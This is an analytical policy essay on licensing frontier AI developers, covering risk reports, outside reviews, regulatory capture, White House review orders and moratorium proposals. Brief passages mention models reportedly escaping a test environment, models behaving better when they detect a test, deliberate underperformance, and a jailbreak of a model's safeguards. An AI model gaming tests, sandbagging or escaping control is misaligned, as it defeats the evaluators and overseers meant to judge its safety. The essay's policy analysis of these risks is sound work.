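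Aviation regulators can do better because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year and minor failures are common enough to count. AI developers have minor failures too. For example, two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sealed testing environment. But a developer that looks harder for its mistakes will find more of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's 186-page document for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous uses. The gap made the company's earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons look too favourable. An official could count this against Anthropic for missing the gap for so long, or in its favour for finding and disclosing a gap that a careless company might still not know about.

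The authority would therefore depend heavily on developers' own accounts of their risks, and outsiders have begun to check how reliable those accounts are. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An authority that judged only Anthropic's written argument might have refused a licence for a model whose risk METR considered very low.

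METR found a more serious problem with the August report. Anthropic wrote in the published version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

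The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company must either observe or expect such a rate, and that AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, read its findings as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Anthropic itself decided when the threshold meant to restrain it applied. On 10 November it wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

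METR could spot the understatement because Anthropic let its evaluators see internal training data and scores for unreleased models, and interview staff, between August and October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits the company for this, and METR called the access unprecedented. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and it controlled what the public saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), though it made no redactions.

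Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. But he defended them because publishing the details could hurt the company's business and help rival labs speed up, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one.

A licensing authority with legal powers could avoid some of these problems. Its staff could demand evidence from every developer, including those that would never have invited METR in, and no company could veto their findings. But they would still have to interpret the evidence. Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure. If people with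 months of access can't narrow the figure any further, an official would struggle to defend in court a decision to revoke a licence because the rate had reached exactly twice the earlier one.

Testing the models directly helps, but a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it would in ordinary use. In the years before 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised when the car was in an emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for it and prosecutors could charge people. A language model can learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and even an honest developer may not know about it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, and the authority can't fix this by hiring more trustworthy testers. Realistic tests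 and monitoring after release would help somewhat. Tests of a model's abilities are more reliable than tests of its inclinations, although a model could also underperform on purpose.

### Staying careful after the licence

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Both had existed when it made the commitments, but competition had since become much more intense. If an authority had licensed Anthropic in January because of those commitments, the basis for the license would have been gone by March.

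The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, made the change one of its three charges against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the other two charges: that Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The Center organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of a reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

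The signatories include the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. These two could not agree on what a safe company would do, so their signatures show how widely people distrust Anthropic rather than how likely it is to have an accident. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed, although their institute had ranked Anthropic first for safety four months earlier. Those positions are consistent, but a licensing authority would have to choose between licensing the best applicant and refusing everyone.

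Anthropic has answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a developer can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting their race ahead of safety. Anthropic then said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its scaling policy, which it had loosened in February. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its overall record supports its strategy.

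A better defence of the February decision is that Anthropic dropped a promise that bound only itself, while its competitors could have carried on without it. A licence would bind all of them, so keeping the promise would no longer mean falling behind. Amodei's November proposals, which include a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next, follow the same logic. On this view, the withdrawal shows that voluntary promises are weak, which is a reason to have a law.

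I think this is right but incomplete, because the licensed developers would still compete with one another. Despite that competition, they would probably keep meeting a condition that an inspector can check, such as secure storage of the weights. But when people call a developer careful, they mostly mean that it is willing to stop when the evidence is ambiguous, and that is much harder to write into a licence.

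Companies also change in ways that no licence controls. Anthropic began with seven people who had left OpenAI largely over safety and now has more than 5,000 employees and public shareholders. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not. The authority could require developers to renew their licences every year, but it would face the same difficulty of judging them each time.

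### What the restriction does to total risk

Much depends on screening, because small risks at each developer add up. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance that all ten avoid an accident is 0.98^10, or 81.7 percent, so the chance of at least one is 18.3 percent. That is far higher than Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk, which works out at a little over 1 percent a year for the whole world if the risk is spread evenly across years, but a serious accident need not cause extinction.

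Suppose an authority licenses three developers and the others obey. If it picks careful ones with a risk of 1 percent each, the total falls to 3.0 percent. If screening fails and the three are no better than average, the total is 5.9 percent. Delaying all ten developers equally might instead give researchers time to halve each one's risk before work resumes. The total would then be zero during the delay, if everyone complied, and 9.6 percent in the first year after it. The last column of the table shows the results if all accidents have one shared cause, so that either every developer has one or none does.

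| Rule | Developers | Yearly risk for each | Total risk, separate causes | Total risk, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 2% | 18.3% | 2% |
| Licences, screening works | 3 | 1% | 3.0% | 1% |
| Licences, screening fails | 3 | 2% | 5.9% | 2% |
| After a delay that halves risk | 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 1% |

When accidents have separate causes, licensing beats delay even if the authority is very bad at screening. But about four-fifths of the fall in risk from 18.3 to 3.0 percent comes from having fewer developers, which the authority could achieve by choosing them at random. If it chose three at random after a successful delay, the risk would be 3.0 percent, the same as with perfect screening. The calculation therefore supports having few developers much more strongly than it supports certifying them as safe.

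That advantage disappears when accidents have a shared cause. Frontier developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw that lets one model escape control may well exist in the others. In that case, reducing the number of developers from ten to three doesn't help unless it also makes them safer, and the only ways to do that are to choose careful developers or wait until researchers know more. The real risk is probably somewhere between the two columns. The benefit of delay is also an assumption. If researchers learn nothing useful in the meantime, all ten developers resume at 2 percent and the delay has only postponed the risk.

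The calculation also assumes that nobody builds without permission. If one developer evades the licensing law and has a 5 percent risk because it works secretly and in a hurry, the total with three careful licence holders rises from 3.0 to 7.8 percent. The same developer could also evade a moratorium, in which case the total risk during the delay would be 5 percent rather than zero.

The calculation doesn't apply to misuse, which depends on who gets hold of a model and how well its safeguards work. One licensed developer with a billion users could enable more misuse than ten small ones. The calculation also omits the power of the licensed companies. Even if all three avoided accidents for decades, they would control a technology that nobody else could lawfully build, and they would have a strong incentive to influence the authority that limited the number of licenses to three.

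## How companies and governments can capture a licensing regime

Companies that hold licences gain whenever the authority refuses one to a rival. For more than fifty years, economists have studied how such companies influence their regulators, mostly in fields such as airlines, dentistry and radio. Their findings help explain why many people became suspicious when leading AI companies asked for licensing. Politicians can also misuse a licensing regime by approving their friends' products and delaying their critics'. In 2026 the American government gave AI companies reason to worry about this, even though it had not passed a licensing law.

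### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can give companies benefits they can't easily get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States and had not let in any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

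Suppose a rule costs each of 200 million customers one dollar a year, and three companies split the money equally. Most customers will never hear of the rule, and none will hire a lobbyist over a dollar. Each company gets about $67 million a year, which is enough to pay for a lot of lobbyists.

Companies still need a public justification for the rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, another economist, described how they find one. Some American states made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on religious grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked having no legal competition one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a law that also helped the bootleggers.

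In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and the leading companies would be the bootleggers, although a company like Anthropic could be both. Yandle's story explains who supports a law but not whether the law is good, and the Baptists may have been right about drink. The story does suggest looking for where the two groups would want different rules. Only the Baptists, for example, would have wanted the police to chase the bootleggers as well. Similarly, people who fear AI want a rule to restrain the licensed companies' riskiest work, whereas a company that only wants protection from competitors wants it to restrain everyone else.

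People often allege capture when they simply dislike a rule. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a higher standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should first describe a rule that would serve the public, in enough detail for others to disagree. They should then show that the actual rule moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause it. Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing proves little by this standard, because Congress never passed a licensing law and a rule that served the public might also have suited OpenAI.

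Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regime. Under weak capture, companies have weakened a rule, but it still does some good. For example, if a drug agency approves a few bad medicines under pressure but keeps hundreds of worse ones off the market, abolishing it would be a mistake. Critics of AI licensing often conclude from signs of industry influence that there should be no licences, but that follows only if the capture is strong.

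### The fixed cost of a licence

An incumbent can benefit from licensing without influencing anybody. Suppose that keeping a licence costs every company $50 million a year in testing, security and legal work, and that each would otherwise keep a fifth of its revenue as profit. Annual profit would fall from $2 billion to $1.95 billion at a company with $10 billion in revenue, and from $100 million to $50 million at one with $500 million in revenue.

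The large company may even come out ahead. If the cost of a licence drives away a rival that would have taken 5 percent of its profit, the company spends $50 million on the licence but avoids losing $100 million. It could therefore lobby to keep the licensing requirement even if its complaints about the paperwork are sincere.

This matters less for companies that train frontier models, because they raise billions of dollars before they sell much. For the newcomer with $4 billion in the earlier example, a year's compliance would cost 1.25 percent of that. The cost hurts most when the rule also covers small companies that adapt other people's models.

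To show capture, a critic would need to find requirements that add cost without adding much safety, and evidence that incumbents pushed for them. A high fixed cost isn't enough, because testing whether a model can help somebody make a virus costs about the same whether the developer has 50 employees or 50,000, and the smaller developer's model may be just as dangerous. Requirements that suggest capture are most likely to be among those that incumbents already meet. For example, a company with 200 security staff can suggest that every licence holder should have 200, and an official who wants to look careful may well agree.

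### Dentists, midwives and radio stations

Occupational licensing provides the most evidence about the long-term effects of licensing. In the early 1950s about 5 percent of American workers needed a state licence for their jobs, and by 2008 about a quarter did. A White House report, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), cited estimates that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 percent. Most of the research it reviewed did not find that licensing improved quality or safety, although quality is hard to measure. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023), Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't. They found that licensing raised wages but reduced employment, and on balance left workers and consumers worse off.

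North Carolina's dental board is a good example of capture. Six of its eight members were practising dentists. When beauty salons began whitening teeth for less money, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to the board even though the state had created it, because no state official had actively supervised what it did.

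Some licences have clearly helped, however. Mark Anderson and colleagues found in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that early American laws requiring midwives to hold a licence reduced deaths among mothers by several percent. Childbirth was very dangerous, and training made it safer. Frontier AI resembles midwifery more than tooth whitening in how much harm a mistake can do, and many of the people harmed would never have chosen to use the product. But states that licensed midwives already knew something about delivering babies safely. Nobody knows as much about building a safe superintelligent system, so an AI authority would have more trouble telling useful licence conditions from useless ones.

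Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he recalls that the government originally meant broadcast licences to promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices, as well as to stop stations from interfering with each other. Broadcasters got these expectations weakened or removed. Their licences gave them economic power, which they turned into political power and used to protect the licences.

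A radio licence is valuable partly because two stations can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place. An AI licence need not be so scarce, because an authority could license everyone who passed its tests. Limiting the number of developers would make licences scarce, but it also reduced the risk most in the earlier example of ten developers with separate accidents. A limit adopted for safety would therefore create the conditions that Wheeler blames for capture.

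Wheeler also doubts that licences could contain AI, given how many models people can download for free. Even radio licensing has been evaded with little equipment: the FCC once closed a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter. He would rather have a new agency set standards for what AI does and apply them to everybody, much as the FCC does for devices that emit radio signals, including a Tickle Me Elmo toy. This would avoid giving a few companies a special right. But a toy that fails the standard only causes some static, and the manufacturer can fix the next batch. A standard that applies after a model has escaped or helped start a pandemic comes too late.

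### What critics expect from AI licences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, made an early case against licensing on their website, AI Snake Oil. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argues that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to find them as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would gain a few years at most, while reducing the number of companies able to build the best models.

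Narayanan and Kapoor expected this concentration to create new dangers. Thousands of apps that depend on one model would share its security flaws. A job applicant might get the same rejection everywhere because every employer used the same system. A few companies would also have great influence over what people can discuss with a chatbot, and could dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture in itself, but Carpenter and Moss would require more evidence before calling it that.

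A delay of a few years could be valuable if researchers used it well, and the argument about falling costs is weaker for the newest models. A model that cost $1 billion to train may be cheap to copy five years later, but defenders may have used that time to prepare. The concern about concentration is harder to answer, because a successful licensing regime would leave fewer companies at the frontier even if every official were honest.

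Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Verge that licensing might become a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which a company could point to its licence and carry on as before, without real liability when its systems caused harm. A legislature could avoid some of this by stating in the law that a licence is no defence in court, though companies would probably lobby hard against such a provision.

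*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) criticizes the use of computation to decide which developers a rule covers, arguing that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Sara Hooker wrote it while leading the research lab at Cohere, an AI company that competes with much larger developers. A fixed threshold will catch smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so a rule that covers only the largest developers when it passes could become a barrier to newcomers without anyone amending it.

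Lobbying is only one way for companies to influence regulation. Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a taxonomy of regulatory capture in AI in 2026. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians consider. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to regulation that emphasised the wrong goals. An AI company may do better with a lenient regulator, unlike Stigler's airlines, which wanted a strict one to keep others out.

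### Making capture harder

Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a minimum size, as Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act do. If the $50 million requirement applied only above $1 billion in revenue, no company would pay more than 5 percent of its revenue, and the company earning $500 million would pay nothing. Incumbents would lobby over the threshold, but anyone can read and object to a number in a statute, so this influence is easier to notice than a quiet change in how officials interpret a test.

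It also matters who chooses the evaluators. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

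An AI authority could copy most of this by collecting a fee from every developer and assigning the evaluators itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model would behave dangerously outside a test, whereas honest engineers measuring the smoke from a chimney should get similar numbers. Few people can do this work, and many of them have worked for the companies or hope to.

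Favouritism is harder to hide when the licensing authority must publish its reasons and companies can appeal. If the authority approves one company's model and refuses a similar one from its rival, it should have to explain the difference to a judge. But large companies can afford more appeals than small ones, and can use them to wear down an authority that is trying to be strict. One remedy is to fund an advocate for the public. Texas has an Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which represents consumers when insurers make requests to their regulator. A similar office for AI could challenge approvals that no competitor had reason to oppose.

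### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

By October 2026, Anthropic had turned its June framework into a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays a Politico report of 16 October that the company's representatives had privately pitched the confidential draft to lawmakers. A spokesperson confirmed the draft was real and said it represented the proposals Anthropic had advocated since June.

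Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

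Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and no official could set standards for them. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The experiment in Gujarat supports his prediction. A factory there didn't need to tie an auditor's fee to the result, because it could hire a different auditor the following year.

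Anthropic's draft would also override state laws written for frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, while leaving child safety laws in place. Hashim finds this largely similar to the FRONTIER Act. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it would probably make restricting a frontier model harder for courts than it is under existing law. Since the Commerce Department could not define what counts as a safe model, only Congress could tighten the rules later.

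*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company had asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't formally contradict this request, because the company could say that the bill was the rigorous law. Hashim thought the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but that it had better provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

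*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the reaction as putting Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the language on state law was "not precise enough", and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would revise the bill. Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas written as a bill, and that the text did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded. Even if a company's draft leaves out some of what it wants, Congress can still see from it what the company would settle for.

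Amodei gave his own account on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read the document and that he described it as less than a formal bill. He said that some congressional offices had asked for language, that his team had exceeded its task by writing a complete text, and that the part on state law was too broad. He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

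This account is plausible, but it would not reassure anyone worried about capture. Congressional offices that lack experts ask the best-informed company to write the first draft, and its staff write one that protects the company, perhaps without the chief executive asking them to. The leak interrupted this process before it affected the law. If Congress had passed the draft unchanged, it would have been a good candidate for what Carpenter calls corrosive capture, in which companies make regulation weaker than the public interest requires. The capture would have been weak if the new federal powers were worth more than the state powers they replaced, and strong otherwise.

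Another explanation Hashim offers for the draft is that Anthropic wanted protection from a capricious administration that had targeted it. The draft's court hearings and narrow grounds for blocking a model would provide that protection. The fear is understandable given the events of that spring and summer.

### How voluntary review turned into approval

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April alarmed officials who had spent a year removing AI rules. By 5 May, the leading labs were cooperating with the White House on a new arrangement, partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Miami Herald cites a Politico report from the same month that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models. Tom's Hardware reported that an early, unsigned draft of the president's order would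 have made this vetting mandatory.

Administration officials split into three camps over this, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, again drawing on Politico's reporting. David Sacks wanted few restrictions. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter ones because foreign adversaries might turn the models into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look, and this view largely won.

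President Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May and signed a milder one on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the voluntary review period shrank from 90 days to 30, which Politico called the industry's latest victory. This is the clearest sign in the episode that a rule moved towards what companies wanted. It still does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better than 30, or that the companies rather than Wiles and Bessent caused the change.

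Under the order, national security agencies would build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. A developer could ask whether an unreleased model was capable enough to fall under the framework, and officials would help choose the "trusted partners" who got early access to it. The order also set up a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). California Insider reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, welcomed the order but wanted Congress to make the review compulsory.

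Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that the framework was never going to stay voluntary, even though the order said it did not create mandatory licensing. The benchmark was secret, so a developer had to approach the government to find out whether the framework covered its model. Developers also had a commercial reason to take part, because officials would help decide who got early access. A company could have refused and bet that the government would do nothing, but Reddy thinks this was unlikely after what the government had already done to Anthropic.

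On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how little the public learned about the reasons. Another private organisation had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, but the public heard of this only from the press. Anthropic said that it had tested the model with government officials beforehand and that they had assured it the model was safe. The government justified its order with verbal evidence, and nobody reported an evaluation by experts.

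Anthropic got the controls lifted through private talks. A small group of approved security teams regained access to Mythos first. When Fable became publicly available again, it had new guardrails that limited what it could do and more often passed requests to a weaker model. These changes may have been sensible, but other developers could not learn much from them because the government had not published what made Fable too dangerous in June or safe enough afterwards.

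OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. It limited the launch at the government's request and told officials which partners had access. Altman called the change "bad news". Axios reported the administration's approval of a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic worked as an unspoken threat to every other developer. OpenAI's prompt cooperation fits this explanation, although a company worried about hacking might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

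The White House finished its AI framework at the start of August. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The government classified the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models count. The framework itself was not classified, but it remained unpublished.

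### The September accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump hosted the heads of the main AI companies and published a document that six of the companies had signed. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). The White House called the document an accord on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI in general. It committed the companies to independent audits and stronger internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described it as a continuation of self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that had strongly criticised the events of June, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step (Londoño, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

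The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

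The accord gives signatories no special legal rights, and a startup can release a model without signing it or hiring an auditor. But each signatory chooses its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and the companies that agreed to the first standards were all very large. If the government began to expect every developer to meet those standards before releasing a model, the accord would become a licence whose terms the incumbents had negotiated.

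### Security and secret decisions

The government had good reason to act in the spring, because delaying the release of a model like Mythos Preview by a few weeks gives people time to fix some of the flaws it can find. Congress could not have acted fast enough, since the FRONTIER Act did not exist as a bill until July. Despite its criticism, the Center for American Progress accepts that the actions over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. There is also a case for officials running their own tests because, as one commentator noted in Axios' *AI+ Government*, the labs have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how powerful their models are.

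Some of the secrecy makes sense too. If officials published the exact hacking tasks in their benchmark, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and criminals would get a list of attacks the government takes seriously. Publishing the thresholds might also reveal to a foreign government how much American testers know.

None of this explains why the unclassified framework itself had to stay private. Officials could have published who decides, how long they have, when they must give reasons and how a company can appeal, without revealing any tests. The June order against Anthropic was also an odd way to protect the public from hackers, because it allowed an American criminal to use Fable but barred Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Officials probably chose export controls because they already existed and worked quickly. But those controls restrict what foreigners may have, so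 they are a poor substitute for a rule about whether a model is safe.

The Center worries most about what a president could do with this power. A president could declare the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. He could also secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics. The Center offers these as possibilities and has no evidence that any of them happened. They are still hard to dismiss, because the public would have no obvious way to find out and because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the administration's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk.

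Londoño, writing for Cato, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. He opposes any AI agency like the Food and Drug Administration because he expects it to punish companies that politicians dislike and fall under the influence of other companies. But he thinks the White House's approach may be worse. A formal agency must tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasoning and allow appeals, and Congress can oversee it. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, also objects to secret discretion, so the complaint is not just partisan.

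Secrecy also helps the companies that officials already know, such as the three that reviewed the draft framework. When outsiders can't read the rules, a good lobbyist helps a company more than a good safety team does. Anthropic was not treated well despite being large and well known, but it had people who could negotiate with the White House for two weeks. A company with 40 employees might have run out of money before the talks ended.

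An emergency order could instead take effect at once, expire after a few weeks, and go to a judge who can read the classified evidence in private, with a public summary of the reasons. The Center wants Congress to pass a law along these lines that also lets Congress overrule a decision. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already have an expiry date and a quick hearing. Under such a law, the government could still have stopped Fable on 12 June, but it would have had to show a judge more than verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

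## A delay that binds every developer

A delay that stops every developer equally gives officials no approvals to hand out, so they cannot approve a friend's model and hold back a critic's. But somebody still has to decide which activities the delay prohibits.

The rule could ban training runs above a compute threshold, systems above some level of capability, or research that leads towards them. To treat developers equally, it has to bind governments and armed forces as well as companies. It also has to state what remains allowed, such as running existing models or training small ones for medicine. Inspectors need a way to check that developers comply. The delay needs either an end date or a condition for ending it, with somebody to judge when developers have met that condition. Any of these details can end up giving some developers a right that others lack.

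### Proposals for a halt

One of the strictest proposals is in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He thought the six-month pause proposed in a letter that March was better than nothing, but did not sign the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, cap the computation anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved, with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries". He might have allowed AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped even that exception if it complicated matters.

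Another 2023 proposal called for countries to pass laws that, from 2025, would bar anyone from training or deploying a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed and approved it. This would have stopped every developer from building larger systems until the regulator existed, and after that it would have been a worldwide licensing regime.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a moratorium as a draft treaty, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A treaty on AI could apply the same rules to every member, as the chemical weapons treaty does by banning the weapons for all, or exempt some states, as the nuclear treaty does by letting five keep theirs.

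The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that exempts nobody. But it doesn't say who would declare the scientific consensus needed to lift the prohibition, or how far short of superintelligence developers must stop. Everyone would still be allowed to build anything weaker, which could include models much more capable than today's.

A month later, MIRI published a detailed plan for such a prohibition, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

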